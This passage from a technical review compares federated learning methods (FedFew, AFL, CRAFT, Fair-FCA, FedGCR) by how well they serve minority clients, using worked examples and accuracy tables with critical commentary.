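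For example, with μ = 0.5, a client whose losses are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 puts 79% of its weight on the first model. A client with a loss of 1.5 on all three models counts about 3.1 times as much as the first client. If 30 clients were like the first and two like the second, the two would have 17% of the total weight instead of 6%. Every client contributes something to every model, so no model goes untrained, as can happen with IFCA. But each client must do three times the communication and training.

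Guo and colleagues multiply each client's loss by its share of all the data before calculating the weights, which works against small clients. If two clients have the same loss but one has a tenth as many examples, its loss appears ten times lower, and the second factor treats it as well served.

They tested the method on skin-lesion photographs from six medical centres, where the differences between clients are real. The table shows accuracy in percent:

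| Method | What each centre uses | Average | Worst centre | Best centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | Its own model | 65.4 | 41.1 | 94.5 |
| Federated averaging | The shared model | 64.7 | 48.5 | 95.2 |
| IFCA | One of several group models | 53.6 | 23.2 | 85.7 |
| FedRep | A shared core and a private head | 64.4 | 48.0 | 94.5 |
| APFL | A mix of shared and local models | 67.8 | 52.9 | 95.5 |
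| Ditto | A model held close to the shared one | 69.5 | 52.2 | 96.7 |
| FedMTL | A model linked to those of related clients | 69.2 | 54.2 | 96.5 |
| FedFew | The best of three models | 69.6 | 55.4 | 95.4 |

FedFew's worst centre did 14 points better than the worst centre under local-only training, and the best centre lost nothing. FedFew led FedMTL by only 1.2 points, and the centre in last place may differ between methods. The clearest result is IFCA's failure. Every centre could reach at least 41.1% alone, so the one that got 23.2% under IFCA lost at least 18 points by joining a cluster. FedRep's private heads did no better than plain averaging, as with DEPRL. The methods that let a centre keep its own model but hold it near the others' did better than both.

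A test on CIFAR-10 raises doubts about where FedFew's advantage comes from. Guo and colleagues varied the number of models, K, from one to ten for 20 clients with different mixtures of classes. Accuracy was highest with one model, at 91.3%, and never fell below 89.4%, compared with 61.2% for federated averaging. They suggest that CIFAR-10 images all come from one distribution, so one good model can serve everyone, and that larger sets of models train more slowly. Since one model did best, the 30-point gain over federated averaging cannot come from having several. A score of 91.3% is surprisingly high for one small network, and would be easier to understand if clients had trained the model a little on their own data before testing it.

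### Giving the minority more weight in a shared model

Another family of methods keeps one model and changes how much each client counts. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed the best-known early version, agnostic federated learning (AFL), in 2019. Instead of minimising an average, AFL looks for the model whose worst weighted loss is lowest:

minimise over w the largest value of λ_1 F_1(w) + … + λ_N F_N(w),

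where the weights λ_i add up to 1 and can shift towards whichever clients have the highest losses. With one majority and one minority group, it raises the minority's weight until the two losses are equal or no further increase helps.

In the blood-pressure problem with 900 and 100 patients and means 0.5 apart, AFL would settle halfway between the two averages. The error would be

δ²/4 + (s²/n_A + s²/n_B)/4 = 0.0625 + 0.0278 = 0.090

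for both groups. For the minority, this is better than plain pooling (0.213) and slightly better than its own estimate (0.100), but worse than the best mix (0.072). The majority's error rises from 0.0125 to 0.090, about seven times as much. The best mix costs the majority nothing, because each group keeps an estimate of its own.

Reweighting raises the minority's influence but reduces the amount of data the estimate effectively uses. If 100 patients get the same total weight as the other 900, the chance error is as large as it would be with 360 equally weighted patients. The problem can be worse for neural networks, which may memorise a few heavily weighted images.

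*CRAFT* (Wang, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) handles conflicts between clients by changing the direction of each step and leaving the objective unchanged. The server first scales every client's update to length 1. It then looks for a step whose overlap with each client's update equals that client's share of the participating clients' data, choosing the one closest to the previous round's step. Because this overlap is positive, the step should reduce each client's loss, at least if the step is small.

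Suppose each update has two components, and 30 majority clients all send (1, 0) while two minority clients both send (−0.6, 0.8). The average is (0.9, 0.05). Its overlap with the minority's update is −0.5, so applying it would raise the minority's loss. In the first round, when there is no previous step, the CRAFT step points along (1, 2) and has an overlap of 1/32 with every client's update. The minority therefore makes as much progress as the majority, although it has only a sixteenth of the clients.

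This works only if such a direction exists. As with FedPCD, there is none once federated averaging has converged with two uniform groups.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and very uneven mixtures of classes, a shared model trained with CRAFT had an average accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 35.6% for federated averaging and 29.4% for AFL. For the worst-served tenth of clients, accuracy was 47.9% with CRAFT, 1.5% with federated averaging and 0% with AFL. Accuracy for the best-served tenth also rose, from 72.7% with federated averaging to 100% with CRAFT. On FEMNIST, average accuracy was 70.6% with CRAFT and 57.0% with federated averaging.

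We can infer little from those gains about a small group with shifted images, because the clients in these tests differed only in their classes or, on FEMNIST, mainly in their writers, and no group formed a majority. Part of the gain may also come from faster training. The CIFAR-10 figures are from round 500, when federated averaging was far below the accuracy the same network can reach with more training, and Wang and colleagues report that accuracy rises faster with CRAFT. Each client also had at most 60 images, so accuracies for individual clients are noisy.

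Wang and colleagues also replaced the averaging step in Ditto with their own, which improved accuracy by 6% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100, in relative terms, across a range of settings. A group can therefore use a better shared model as the starting point for its own.

### Clustering that also weighs fairness

Yang and colleagues changed the rule by which clients choose a cluster. In their algorithm Fair-FCA, client i picks the model k with the lowest value of

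γ × (loss of model k on the client's data) + (1 − γ) × (fairness gap of model k on the client's data).

The fairness gap is the difference between two demographic groups within a client's data, for example in how often men and women get a positive answer. When γ = 1, the rule is the same as IFCA's. The rule also resembles IFCA-MIR, in which clients weigh loss against the risk of a privacy attack, and it has a similar side effect on small groups.

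An artificial example with eight clients shows this. Clients 1 and 3 have data unlike the other six, so they are the minority. They also happen to have identical distributions for their two demographic groups, as do four of the majority clients. As γ falls, majority clients join the minority's cluster:

| γ | Clients in the minority's cluster | Clients in the other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
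| 0.8 | 1, 3, 8 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 0.5 | 1, 3, 7, 8 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 0.3 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 0 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 5 |

At γ = 0, four of the six clients in that cluster come from the majority, and the minority no longer has a model of its own. The demographic gap within clients shrinks and accuracy falls. Yang and colleagues also found a smaller gap and somewhat lower accuracy on real census data. They present most of the results as charts. The method suits networks where discrimination inside each client is a concern, but it could harm a minority of clients whose main problem is low accuracy.

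### Starting from a pretrained network

A group with few images can also benefit from data outside the federation. In *FedGCR*, Cheng, Yeh and colleagues start with a vision transformer, a type of image network, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They freeze this network, so clients train only a few small parts around it.

The transformer cuts each image into patches and processes them as a sequence, to which clients add trainable vectors called prompts. All clients share the same prompts and train the same small extra network, which adjusts the prompts for each image. The transformer first processes the image alone, the extra network turns the result into an adjustment, and the transformer then processes the image again with the adjusted prompts. A photographed house number and a handwritten digit therefore get different prompts, even though neither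 group has separate parameters.

Each client also sends the server its average adjustment, which the server uses to sort clients into groups. The server then gives more weight to clients and groups with high losses. If a client's loss and its group's average loss are both twice those of another client, it gets four times the weight.

The researchers tested the two parts separately on Digit-Five, which combines five kinds of digit images, from handwriting to house numbers. The commonest kind had ten times as many clients as the rarest:

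| What the clients and server used | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between the five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain federated averaging | 60.6% | 26.8 points |
| Reweighting only | 63.0% | 23.0 points |
| Adjusted prompts only | 79.5% | 16.6 points |
| Both | 82.7% | 12.3 points |

Reweighting alone added 2.4 points to average accuracy, and the adjusted prompts added 18.9. AFL did about as well as reweighting alone, averaging 61.8%. Letting the model treat the groups differently raised accuracy far more than changing how much each group counted. Sorting the clients correctly mattered little. Average accuracy was still 82.6% with three clusters for the five kinds of image, when some clients had to share a cluster with clients that had a different kind.

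These averages are a poor guide to accuracy on the rarest kind of image. The clustering accuracies Cheng and colleagues report imply 22 clients, so the rarest kind probably had a single client, whose result would make up less than a twentieth of the average. They don't give the accuracy for each kind. They also did not train the same method from scratch, so the table shows what the prompts add but not how much the group gains from pretraining. That gain could be much smaller for a minority whose scans look nothing like ordinary photographs.
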